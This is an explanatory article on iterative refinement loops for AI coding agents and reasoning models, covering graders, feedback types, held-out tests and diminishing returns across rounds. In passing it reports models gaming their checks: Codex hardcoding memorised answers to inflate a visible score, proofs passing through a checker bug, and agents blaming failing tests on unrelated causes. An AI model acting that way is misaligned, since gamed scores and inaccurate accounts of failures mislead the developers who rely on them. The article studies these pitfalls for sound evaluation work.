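# Refining AI outputs in a loop against a test: when more rounds bring real gains

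## The parts of a refinement loop

A refinement loop is a procedure for improving the output of a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model attempts a task, a test scores the attempt, and the model uses the feedback to revise it. Each cycle of attempt, test and feedback is one round, and the rounds repeat until a stopping rule ends the run. Most published examples come from software development, where a computer can run the test in seconds or minutes, but the procedure can also work on a mathematical proof or an exam question.

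Anthropic's short guide *Loop engineering* (2026) gives the example of raising a homepage's Lighthouse score to 90 or above, and stopping after five tries. Lighthouse is a Google program that grades web pages on loading speed and other qualities. The goal is a homepage that works well for its visitors. An attempt is one edited version of the page's code. The success test is the explicit check that decides whether an attempt meets the goal, here a score of at least 90, and Lighthouse is the grader that applies it. Feedback is whatever the model learns about the result, which could be the score alone or a full list of slow-loading images. The budget is five tries, and the stopping rule ends the run when the page reaches 90 or after the fifth try, whichever comes first. The success test differs from the goal, since visitors want a page that works well and don't care about the score itself.

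The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
history = empty
best_score = minus infinity
repeat up to BUDGET times:
    attempt = model(goal, history)
    score, feedback = grader(attempt)
    if score > best_score:
        best, best_score = attempt, score
    if score >= TARGET:
        leave the loop
    add (attempt, score, feedback) to history
return attempt    (the last one)  or  best    (the highest-scoring one)
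```

The model writes its first attempt with an empty history, then revises on every later pass. The final line could return either the last attempt or the best-scoring one. These are the same when a run reaches its target, because the loop stops at the first attempt that does so. If the budget runs out first, they can differ. For example, if three attempts score 4, 8 and 6 out of 10, returning the last gives the 6, while returning the best gives the 8.

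Returning the best-scoring attempt requires a reliable grader. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) return any attempt that passes when they have tests, and the last attempt when they have none. Some loops also undo every change that fails to raise the score, so that each revision starts from the best version so far. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) used such a loop to build software that identifies Quran verses in speech-recognition transcripts.

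Practical stopping rules need more than a target and a cap. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, distinguishes five ways for a run to end: success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled (several rounds without progress) and exhausted (no budget left). An error or an empty budget never counts as success. Stopping rules also need to guard against lucky passes. Zarar (2026), in *Replacing prompts with loops*, describes a loop for repairing flaky tests, which fail on one run and pass on the next with no change to the code. The loop stops only after three clean runs in a row, or twenty runs in all. Three clean runs can still miss a fault. If a leftover fault makes the tests fail one run in five, three runs in a row will all pass about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

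A refinement loop changes only the text the model works from, whereas training makes lasting changes to its weights, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likens the loop to reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) that happens while the model is in use. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the lessons of a run disappear with the text that holds them unless the model or a script saves them to a file.

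A loop also differs from repeatedly telling a model to "improve this", because that request comes with no test. Wang and colleagues measured both on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks. Without tests, five successive attempts raised the average success rate of three models only from 68.2% to 69.3%, and one of the three, GPT-5.4, got worse. With tests, the models solved 87.1% of the tasks at some point in five attempts, against 67.6% for a single attempt. Some of that gain comes from having five attempts and a test to identify a successful one.

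### From Self-Refine to goal commands

The idea goes back at least to two papers from March 2023. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write a draft, criticise it and revise it, for up to four rounds. Across seven tasks, from dialogue to code optimisation, the revised outputs beat single drafts by about 20 percentage points on average. The procedure normally returned the last draft, but a revision could improve one aspect and spoil another, so in such cases they used numerical scores to choose among drafts. On arithmetic word problems, ChatGPT improved only from 74.8% to 75.0%, because for 94% of the problems it found nothing wrong with its own answer. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose above five points.

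Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, split the work among an actor that makes the attempt, an evaluator that scores it, and a third model that turns the result into a written note for the next try. For programming, the evaluator used up to six tests that the model had written for itself. GPT-4's success rate on HumanEval, a standard set of small Python problems, rose from 80% to 91%. When the researchers took the tests away on 50 hard Rust problems, success fell to 52%, below the 60% the model achieved without revision. The difference is four problems, so the exact figure means little, but their explanation is sensible: with no test to end the run, the model kept editing programs that were already correct.

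Loops reached everyday programming as scripts, and toolmakers later built them into coding agents (models with tools for editing and running code). In July 2025 the developer Geoffrey Huntley published the "Ralph Wiggum" technique, a one-line script that restarts a coding agent on the same instructions indefinitely, with progress saved in files. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, reported on 30 April 2026 that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had a new command that keeps it working until it judges the goal complete or uses up its budget. Anthropic's Claude Code added a similar command in May. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* advises users to name one objective, one stopping condition and the commands that prove progress.

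According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code uses a separate small model that reads the conversation after every turn and returns one of three verdicts: met, not yet met, or impossible. It also gives a short reason, which serves as feedback for the next turn if the verdict is "not yet met". The small model doesn't run commands itself, so it can check a condition such as "all tests pass" only if Claude runs the tests and the output appears in the conversation.

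It is hard to establish how common these loops have become. Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, searched 36,710 public software repositories and found autonomous loops in 217. That is probably an undercount of loops in general, because a goal typed into a session may not leave a trace in the repository. They also reviewed practitioners' writing about such loops and found large claims of benefit but no systematic evidence for them.

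### Score and true quality

The score is the grader's estimate of an attempt's true quality, which is how well the attempt does what the user wanted. The grader can err by accepting a bad attempt (a false pass) or rejecting a good one (a false fail).

A false pass ends the loop with a bad output, while a false fail leads to another round, in which the model may identify the test as wrong and leave its answer alone. Shinn and colleagues therefore preferred false fails. Their results support their concern about false passes. On HumanEval, only 1.4% of the programs that passed the model's self-written tests were wrong, and the loop helped a great deal. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, 16.3% were wrong, and the loop finished at 77%, below the 80% of a single attempt. False fails can also do harm, since a model that relies on a faulty test may break correct code to pass it.

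Developers hold back some tests to check whether a rising score reflects real improvement. The loop receives the results of visible tests and can work towards passing them, but it never receives the results of held-out tests, which check the same goal. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes a system that makes 40 to 70% of its tests visible and hides the rest, including reworded requests and boundary cases such as an order exactly at the refund limit. In production, any hidden test that fails becomes visible. This is a good way to fix a product, but that test can no longer serve as an independent check.

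The Quran-verse loop shows that memorised answers can inflate a visible score. In a first study with no held-out data, Askarbekuly and colleagues found that Codex's error was about ten times lower than Claude Code's. But Codex's programs contained between 19 and 41 verse identifiers written directly into the code, largely memorised answers to particular recordings. In a second study, the researchers added held-out recordings and told both agents about them. The memorised answers and the tenfold gap disappeared. The researchers had also removed the expected answers from the failure reports and isolated the runs from one another, so the change can't be attributed to the held-out recordings alone.

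### Four graders and their errors

A proof checker comes closest to a perfect grader. Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify, has a small core program, the kernel, that accepts a proof only if every step follows. But the kernel checks only the formal statement, and somebody has to translate the intended theorem into that form. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (roughly, a closed and bounded one) attains its maximum. Swapping two words in the formal version changes it to say only that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as high, which is trivially true because each point is as high as itself. The kernel then accepts a one-line proof, which is a false pass. If the formal version instead omits the requirement that the set be nonempty, the statement is false for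 the empty set, so even a correct argument for the real theorem can't pass.

Such slips are common enough to matter. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on about 10,000 formal problems, many of them variants of one another, and certified 398 defects, including statements with counterexamples and statements whose assumptions contradict each other. Faults in the checking software itself are rarer. A bug in older versions of Lean let a proof command report success without the kernel checking the proof, and at least three published proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug.

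A finite test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. It makes both errors routinely: it gives a false pass when no test touches the fault, and a false fail when a test demands some detail that the task never required. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TestPrism*, asked coding agents to write test suites for 300 tasks, then ran each suite on five correct and five incorrect programs. The suites by Claude Fable 5.1, the strongest agent overall, accepted 73% of the correct alternatives to the reference solution and rejected 79% of the incorrect programs. Only 28% of its suites judged everything correctly. Human-made benchmarks have the same trouble. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of problems that models often failed in a well-known coding benchmark, and at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject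 working solutions. (Auditing the problems that models fail will naturally turn up more false fails than a random sample would.)

The chance that a passing attempt is actually good depends on how many of the attempts are good to begin with. Suppose a grader accepts 73% of good attempts and 21% of bad ones. If half of all attempts are good, about 22% of those that pass are bad. If only one attempt in ten is good, about 72% of those that pass are bad. The same tests can therefore work well on an easy task but be misleading on a hard one, where fewer attempts are good.

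Measured speed has a different weakness, which is that it varies slightly from run to run. A program slightly too slow for the limit will eventually pass if the loop measures it often enough, and one that is only just fast enough will sometimes fail. Kenny (2026), in *Building Autonomous Goal Loops That Deliver*, restores the whole system to a known state before each round and records no score when something in the environment is broken. Repeated measurement also helps. A speed target still needs a test suite beside it, because even careful timing won't reveal that a fast program returns wrong answers.

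The language-model judge can assess things that no script can, such as whether an explanation is clear. It makes both kinds of error, and its errors depend on how its instructions are worded. ChatGPT gave an early false pass when it approved its own incorrect arithmetic. Designers seem to treat such judges as a fallback. Macedo classified 50 loops from a public catalogue by hand and found that 25 relied mainly on a deterministic check, such as a program's exit code, and 11 relied mainly on a model's judgement.

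### An invented example: parsing dates

Suppose a developer wants a function that reads dates as people type them and converts them to a standard form. True quality is the share of future users' dates that the function will read correctly. The loop receives ten visible tests, and the developer keeps fifty held-out tests outside it.

| Round | Visible tests passed | Held-out pass rate |
|---|---|---|
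| 1 | 6 of 10 | 70% (35 of 50) |
| 2 | 9 of 10 | 88% (44 of 50) |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 86% (43 of 50) |

After round 1, three of the four visible failures occur because the function requires the day before the month and cannot read "March 3, 2026". The model rewrites the function to accept either order. Nine held-out dates start to pass and none stop passing. This gain is real, because if the revision had been as likely to break a date as to fix one, all nine changes would be improvements only once in 512 times.

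The function still fails one visible test, "5 Sept 2026". The model adds a line that replaces "Sept" with "Sep" before the function reads the date. The test then passes, the score is perfect and the loop stops. But "September" also begins with "Sept", so the new line turns "5 September 2026" into "5 Sepember 2026", which the function cannot read. The visible tests don't reveal this error because only one test, a held-out one, spells out the month in full.

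A drop of one date in fifty is too small to prove that the function got worse overall, but nothing in the held-out results suggests that it got better, even though the visible score rose by ten points. The useful warning sign is that the two scores stopped rising together. The size of the gap between them would have been a poor warning, because the held-out score was the higher of the two in round 1.

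Both return rules select the function from round 3, because it is both the last attempt and the best-scoring one. A developer who looked at the held-out column would choose round 2 instead, and would probably be right. But that developer could no longer report 88% as an independent estimate of true quality, because they used the held-out tests to choose the function.

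## What the model learns from a failed test

A failed test gives the model a reason to revise and may also show it what to change. *Experimental Settings in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) makes this point about code, noting that developers describe testing as validation, but that in a loop the model also uses the test output to choose its next edit. The table lists five kinds of feedback, from least content to most, for the first version of the date-reading function, which failed four of its ten visible tests.

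| Feedback | What the model receives | What it can infer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only its own attempt | Whatever it can find by rereading or checking the code itself |
| One bit | "Failed" | The function has a fault somewhere, so it should keep working |
| Names of failed tests | "March 3, 2026" and three other dates | What the failures share: in three of the four, the month comes first |
| Error messages | For "March 3, 2026": expected a number, found "March" | The step at which the function broke |
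| Unmet requirements | "Must accept the month before the day" | The rule it broke, which also covers dates outside the tests |

A single pass-or-fail verdict has two possible values, whereas the results of ten named tests can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. But feedback with more information isn't necessarily more useful, since a long error log may have nothing to do with the fault.

### Revising with no feedback

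Without feedback, a model has to find its own mistakes before it can fix them, and early models were bad at finding them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school mathematics problems and then answer again. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one revision and to 89.0% after two, because the model changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Accuracy rose, to 97.5%, only when the researchers used the answer key to stop the loop at the first correct answer. Earlier reports of successful self-correction on reasoning tasks, including some of the results in *Reflexion*, had also relied on an answer key.

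Part of the gain from checking answers against an answer key may require no reasoning. On a five-option multiple-choice test, GPT-3.5's score rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with up to two revisions. Crossing out each rejected option and guessing at random among the rest would have raised it to about 88%.

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. They do much of their checking during that first attempt, so asking them to look again does less harm than it did in 2023 but often brings little gain. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five newer models one unaided revision. The strongest, Gemini Pro, improved from 80.9% to 82.3% on open-ended reasoning puzzles and from 34.2% to 35.4% on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Revision turned 10.6% of its exam answers from wrong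 to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled.

The clear exception was SAT, a logic problem in which the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Solutions are hard to find, but a model can easily check one without help by testing it against the conditions. One revision removed about two thirds of the models' errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

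*Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (Tu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains for eight reasoning models, among them GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on mathematics, coding and knowledge questions. When the models criticised each attempt before making the next, accuracy was 5.6 points higher on average than when they simply tried again. With outside signals, such as the results of public tests, the gain was 11.1 points. On the coding tasks, average accuracy was 66.4% with no feedback, 73.4% with self-criticism and 75.0% with test results. These figures probably overstate the accuracy a user would get in every condition, because the researchers took the best accuracy within twenty rounds, and a user without an answer key can't know which round that was.

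Unaided revision can make output much worse if the model no longer sees the original task. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) gave models only their previous output and a short instruction such as "Improve it", without repeating the task. Under one such instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's code passed its tests 90% of the time on the first turn. Pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth turn.

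### One bit

A model can learn from a pass-or-fail verdict whether to keep looking for a fault, but not where the fault is. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six frontier models resubmit their answers up to 999 times. In one condition the models learned only that the answer had been saved, and in the other they learned whether it was correct. Repeated submission helped on all five main benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench. The verdict made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam and on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks.

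A simple pass-or-fail verdict can provide most of the benefit of feedback. *GraphInstruct* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on generating graphs (networks of points and links) that satisfy stated constraints. The verdict alone brought 75% of the total gain, and details of the failed constraints brought the rest. These figures conflict with the paper's claim that the richness of the error signal is the main factor. Developers may also limit feedback to pass or fail to make overfitting to the grader harder.

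False verdicts lower a model's accuracy modestly. When Tu and colleagues told models that every answer was wrong, or that every answer was right, accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 points on competition mathematics and 2.6 points on graduate-level science questions.

### What error messages leave out

Models can do worse with detailed feedback than when they are told only that the code is wrong. Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, repeated an earlier experiment in which models had one chance to repair each of 394 faulty Python programs. The vaguest feedback was "The code is wrong. Please fix it."

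| Feedback | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| "The code is wrong" | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| Test output | 60.4% | 66.6% |
| Warnings from a code checker | 54.1% | 55.9% |
| Comments by a model imitating a human reviewer | 50.2% | 56.0% |

Test output improved results by three or four points, but warnings from a code checker and comments from an imitation reviewer made them worse, probably because they led the model to fix the wrong things. A code checker reads a program without running it, so many of its warnings are unrelated to why a test failed. The imitation reviewer was a weaker model that could be mistaken.

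In a smaller Java experiment, showing the model the test output helped no more than telling it only that the test had failed. Those tests used a kind of check that doesn't show the expected and actual values when it fails, so the output added little information. Both models tested on Python date from 2024, and the effects may not be the same size in current models.

Good error messages help the model locate the fault. *FLARE* (2026) added a prediction of the faulty line to the ordinary test output, and the repair rate on one set of coding problems rose from 50.3% to 54.9%. Knowing the location helps less when the whole approach is wrong. *MathAdv* (2026) gave models error messages from the Lean proof checker for up to three turns. The messages helped the models correct faulty syntax but didn't reliably rescue a proof with a bad plan. Once the syntax was fixed, the proofs often failed for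 deeper reasons, such as a theorem applied where it doesn't hold.

Keeping a failed attempt in a model's history can make the model more likely to repeat it. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), six small models were given a tool call they had just made and the error it had produced. They repeated the call exactly in 19% of cases, though they had never chosen it before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the failed call in the transcript, whatever message followed it. For small models, it may therefore be better to summarise a failed attempt than to keep it word for word.

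An error message can also identify a fault without supplying the knowledge needed to fix it. If a program calls a function that doesn't exist, the message will name that function but may not show which one to use instead. In *Reliable LLM-Generated Programs for High-Energy Physics Experiments through Graph-Grounded Software Knowledge*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the value of supplying that knowledge. They worked with ROOT, a large software framework that particle physicists use to analyse data, and collected 113 programs written by the model DeepSeek V4 Pro that had failed on their first run.

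Each program went through two repair loops of up to five rounds, both starting from the same code and error output. In one loop, the model received the raw error output. In the other, a planning model read the output first and could fetch up to three relevant pieces of ROOT's own code. After one round, the model had repaired 38.1% of the programs with raw error output and 46.0% with planning and retrieval. After five rounds, it had repaired 59.3% and 77.9%. It repaired 26 programs only with planning and retrieval, and five only with raw error output.

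In this comparison, a program counted as a success if it ran cleanly, even if its results were wrong. But a separate comparison with reference solutions, on 85 of the tasks, also favoured retrieval, by 65.9% to 51.8%. The cause of the gain is less clear, because the plain loop lacked both the retrieved code and the planner. Some of the difference may come from having a second model interpret the error.

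Longer hints don't always help more. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) gave a model code-repair hints that another model had derived from the correct fix. Without a hint, the model succeeded 44.5% of the time. The shortest hints added 2.5 percentage points, hints of about 180 words added 9.0, and longer ones added less than 9.0.

### RefineBench and the list of unmet requirements

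*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared unaided revision with the richest kind of feedback in the first table. The benchmark has 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including essay questions from Korean universities, questions from the California bar exam and mathematics problems. Each problem comes with a checklist of yes-or-no questions, 9.9 on average, such as whether an essay identifies the main phenomenon in a passage. Some checklists came from the institutions that set the problems. For most of the others, language models drafted the questions from a reference answer and the researchers revised them. Six experts with doctorates reviewed a sample of 854 items and judged 96.1% appropriate.

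Each model had up to five turns, a first attempt and as many as four revisions. After each turn, GPT-4.1 applied the checklist, and an answer passed only if it satisfied every item. In the unaided condition, the model saw none of the results and decided for itself when to stop. In the guided condition, it saw which items it had failed. For five of the 34 models, the table gives the percentage of problems passed.

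| Model | First attempt | Turn 5, unaided | Turn 5, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points from unaided revision, and Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 0.8. One reason may be that models tend to confirm their earlier answer instead of looking for a new approach. DeepSeek-R1 mostly did this, and its reasoning became 69.7% shorter over the later turns. Gains were larger in some fields, such as law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points.

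Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain in the guided column came mostly from learning the criteria. When the researchers showed it the whole checklist without marking which items it had failed, it reached 75.8%, closing about 70% of the gap between unaided and guided revision. A user could have put those criteria in the original request.

Huang and colleagues found something similar in 2023 with a writing task from *Self-Refine* that requires including a given set of concepts in a text. The original feedback prompt explained this requirement more fully than the first prompt did. When they put the full instructions in the first prompt, a single attempt scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

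The guided scores may also overstate true quality, because the checklist used for feedback was also used for scoring, which made it a visible test in the previous section's terms. The partial-feedback condition partly corrects for this. The researchers revealed only half of each checklist, so the other half served as a held-out test. The models handled the revealed items accurately but still struggled with faults they hadn't been shown. A loop with an incomplete list of requirements is therefore likely to fix what is on the list and leave much of the rest unchanged.

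### Tests the model writes for itself

A model with no outside test can write its own and revise against the results, which is closer to a real test loop than revising unaided. Such tests gave mixed results on small Python problems in *Reflexion*, and they seem to be only weakly informative on larger software.

In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ten coding agents built 73 software features in stages, each extending the agent's own earlier code. The agents could run any tests they liked but never saw the results of the hidden tests that followed each stage. The agent's last test run passed in 73.8% of stages. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages.

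That comparison makes the agents' tests look slightly worse than they were, because most stages belong to both groups. Stages that ended on a failing test run passed the hidden tests 45.2% of the time. When the researchers compared agents on the same stage of the same task, the hidden-test pass rate was five points higher for those that ended on a passing run. This is still a very weak signal, since the published figures imply that the agents' own tests ended up passing for roughly 77% of the correct stages and 70% of the faulty ones.

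One cause is that the same agent writes the code and the test, so if it misreads a requirement, the mistake can end up in both. Even when the checks covered every acceptance criterion, only 54.9% of stages passed the hidden tests. Another cause is that agents rarely went back to their earlier work. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. When agents did notice, they repaired the error in 34 of 50 cases, which fits the RefineBench finding that models are better at fixing faults than at finding them.

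The agents also made poor use of the failures they did see. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended on a failing test run, the agent attributed the failure to an unrelated or pre-existing problem. It had checked that explanation by running the test on the code it started from in only 23 of those stages.

Tests may have helped along the way even if they give only a weak signal at the end of a stage. An agent that writes a test, finds a bug and fixes it will finish with a passing test whether or not other bugs remain. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined the overall effect of agent-written tests on 500 real software issues. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them for 83.6% and solved 74.4%. The researchers then told four models to write more tests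 or fewer. The number of solved issues changed by at most 13 for any model, and no change was statistically significant. The agents could still run each project's existing tests, so this result concerns the value of additional ones.

Giving an agent instructions about testing often didn't help in an experiment that the software engineer Dan Luu ran in August 2026. For *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, he had GPT-5.6 Sol implement Zstd, a data compression format, from its written specification. He compared 26 sets of instructions, from "Make no mistakes" to formal proof, with 80 runs of each at two levels of effort, and scored every run on hidden tests. Giving no instructions about testing worked better than most of the alternatives. The agents usually got their own tests to pass, but the tests were poor. For a feature that handles four streams of data, for example, an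 agent would supply four identical streams, so the test couldn't detect a program that mixed them up.

In *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, Luu repeated the Zstd task with the next model and found that it passed every hidden test in over 99% of runs at medium effort, compared with about 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also used the testing techniques more sensibly. When told to test with random inputs, it now built inputs that reached different parts of the program and exposed real bugs. The Zstd results can't show whether better testing improved the code, because almost every run passed all the hidden tests.

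Luu therefore moved to a harder task, reimplementing the document converter Pandoc, on which no set of instructions led to a perfect program. This time many of the testing techniques beat the default. But each had only 25 runs, so the default runs may have been unlucky, and Luu declines to say which techniques are actually better. Test-driven development, in which the agent writes each test before the code it covers, did poorly with both models. On Pandoc, its scores on the hidden tests were low relative to its scores on the visible ones.

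## Why the first rounds bring most of the gain

Even with good feedback, most refinement loops improve quickly and then slow down. When an attempt can only pass or fail, the marginal gain of a round is the share of all tasks that the loop solves for the first time in that round. If a loop has solved 60 of 100 tasks after two rounds and 66 after three, the third round's marginal gain is six percentage points. (A measured score such as a program's speed can keep rising for much longer.)

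In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models from 2024 and 2025 one attempt at each of the 164 HumanEval problems and then up to four revisions, with the error message as feedback. This gives 1,148 model-problem pairs in total.

| Attempt | Unsolved beforehand | Newly solved | Share of the unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 1,148 | 919 | 80% |
| Revision 1 | 229 | 78 | 34% |
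| Revision 2 | 151 | 21 | 14% |
| Revision 3 | 130 | 16 | 12% |
| Revision 4 | 114 | 4 | 4% |

The first two revisions produced 99 of the 119 repairs. Between the first revision and the last, repairs per revision fell from 78 to 4, while the number of unsolved problems only halved. The remaining problems were therefore much harder for the models to repair.

Some of the early repairs were probably trivial. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 73.2% of the problems at first, partly because its written reasoning sometimes got mixed up with its code. It gained more from revision than any other model.

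### Plateaus and regressions

A loop plateaus when further rounds bring no gain, and regresses when a round breaks something that worked. Arimbur's totals could not regress, because each problem left the loop as soon as a program passed its tests. Without such a test, a model can keep revising a correct program and break it.

Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, repeatedly asked two small models to find and fix bugs in 800 competition programs, some of them already correct. The models saw only the current version of the code and no test results. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made one fix at a time to programs that had started out correct, each revision had a 29.3% chance of breaking a working program and a 6.2% chance of repairing a broken one.

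Repairs and breakages can cancel out. If a share c of programs is correct, the repair rate is α and the damage rate is β, then one round repairs α(1 − c) of all programs and breaks βc. The two are equal when c = α/(α + β), which for these rates is about 17%. The share of correct programs would settle there whatever it was at the start. (The rates varied during the runs, so 17% is only a rough guide.)

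The success rate can stay flat even when many correct programs break between rounds. Some programs in the experiment alternated indefinitely between a correct version and an incorrect one. A developer can distinguish this from a true plateau by checking which tasks pass in each round as well as how many.

### The curve for repeated attempts

Returns would fall even if the model never got any worse at the task. Suppose each attempt solves a given task with chance p, independently of earlier attempts. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Across tasks with different values of p, the share solved after k attempts is the average:

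S(k) = average over tasks of [1 − (1 − p)^k]

The marginal gain of attempt k is the average of p(1 − p)^(k−1), the chance of failing k − 1 times and then succeeding.

In a hypothetical set, half the tasks have p = 0.5, a quarter have p = 0.1, and a quarter have p = 0, meaning the model can never solve them.

| Attempts made | Tasks solved | Chance that the next attempt solves an unsolved task | Share of unsolved tasks that are impossible |
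|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 27.5% | 25% |
| 1 | 27.5% | 20.3% | 34% |
| 2 | 42.3% | 14.3% | 43% |
| 5 | 58.7% | 5.5% | 60% |
| 10 | 66.2% | 2.7% | 74% |
| No limit | 75% | 0% | 100% |

The second attempt adds 14.8 points and the tenth adds one. The gain shrinks because the model solves most of the easy tasks early, while its chance of solving any given task stays the same from the first attempt to the tenth. In a set of 100 tasks, five attempts leave fewer than two of the 50 easy tasks unsolved, along with 15 of the 25 hard ones and all 25 impossible ones.

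Some faults are also harder to repair than others. Arimbur's models eventually repaired about 77% of programs that used an undefined name, 66% of those with a syntax error, and 45% of those that ran but gave a wrong answer. Wrong answers therefore make up a growing share of the remaining failures.

Removing the easy tasks makes the curve less steep. If every task had p = 0.1, it would take seven attempts to solve half of them. Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, used the 32 of 450 programming problems that their four models had failed most often. In a trial on ten of these, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 kept improving until the eighth round. Ten problems are too few to determine the exact round at which gains stop, but such late gains are consistent with a pool that has few easy tasks.

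Most real task sets seem to be more sharply divided between easy and hard tasks than the worked example. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, analysed 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents, with many repeated attempts at the same software issues. They measured how alike those attempts were with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if attempts at the same task agree no more than attempts at different tasks, and 1 if they always end the same way. It was between 0.71 and 0.82 in all four combinations of model and scaffold (the prompts, tools and control code around a model), compared with 0.26 in the worked example.

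That difference directly affects how much trying again helps. If m is the average success rate and r the correlation, a second independent attempt adds m(1 − m)(1 − r) to the success rate. With m = 27.5%, raising r from 0.26 to 0.75 cuts the gain from 14.8 percentage points to 5.0.

### How revisions differ from independent attempts

The derivation assumes that earlier failures on a task don't change the chance p of solving it next time. That is reasonable for fresh attempts, but a revision starts from a failed attempt and its feedback. Useful feedback can raise p from one round to the next, but seeing the failed attempt can lower it, even to zero if the model just writes the same program again.

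*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, shows how often that happens. It covers GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, working in Python and Java on four sets of programming problems: HumanEval, MBPP+, and the introductory and competition problems from APPS. Each model wrote five initial programs per task, and the researchers followed the failed ones through repeated revision. In one condition the model received only a critique of its latest program, and in the other it also received the full history of its revisions.

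In the study, the first revision brought 53% of the total gain in the share of tests a program passed. After that revision, the programs that would eventually recover were already 46 percentage points ahead of the rest on this measure.

Recovery depended mostly on the task. A failed program was 36 times more likely to recover if at least one of the model's other initial programs for that task had passed. Success on these other attempts correlated with recovery at 0.71, compared with 0.31 for the share of tests the failed program itself had initially passed. A nearly correct program on a task the model otherwise always fails is therefore less likely to recover than a poor program on a task it sometimes solves.

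With independent attempts at the tasks in the worked example, a failed program would recover within ten further attempts 91% of the time if one of the other four had passed and 27% of the time if none had, a ratio of about 3.4. The much larger ratio of 36 suggests that the models could solve a task either fairly easily or hardly at all, and that revision seldom moved a task from one group to the other. Some of the tasks they could hardly solve may also have had faulty tests.

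Of the programs that never recovered, about 38% stayed the same for ten attempts when the model was given only the critique, and about 49% did when it was given the full history. Including the history didn't improve the recovery rate overall, and it lowered the rate on the competition problems by 7.5 points. This fits the earlier finding that small models tend to repeat a failed tool call that is still in their transcript.

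More time and reasoning within a round don't necessarily help either. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) compared how well current models repaired their robotics programs after feedback. DeepSeek V4 took the most time and wrote 69,200 tokens of reasoning per round of feedback, but gained only 6 points. GPT-6 Sol gained 20 points with 3,200 tokens, in sessions of about three minutes. The models that improved little had made only slight changes to their programs.

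### Repairing the wrong cause

A model that keeps changing its work can still make no progress if it has misunderstood the fault. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,794 runs by coding agents on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, using seven models and three scaffolds. For each of the 1,184 failed runs, they marked the error that decided the outcome and the point after which the agent never recovered. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked every one.

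Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7. A step is a single action, so it is usually much smaller than a round. Half were past recovery by about step 12, but visible signs of failure typically appeared only around step 16. In one run, GPT-5 tried to enter a project's folder with a command that failed silently. It then built an entire website in the wrong place, and the first error message appeared 21 steps after the mistake.

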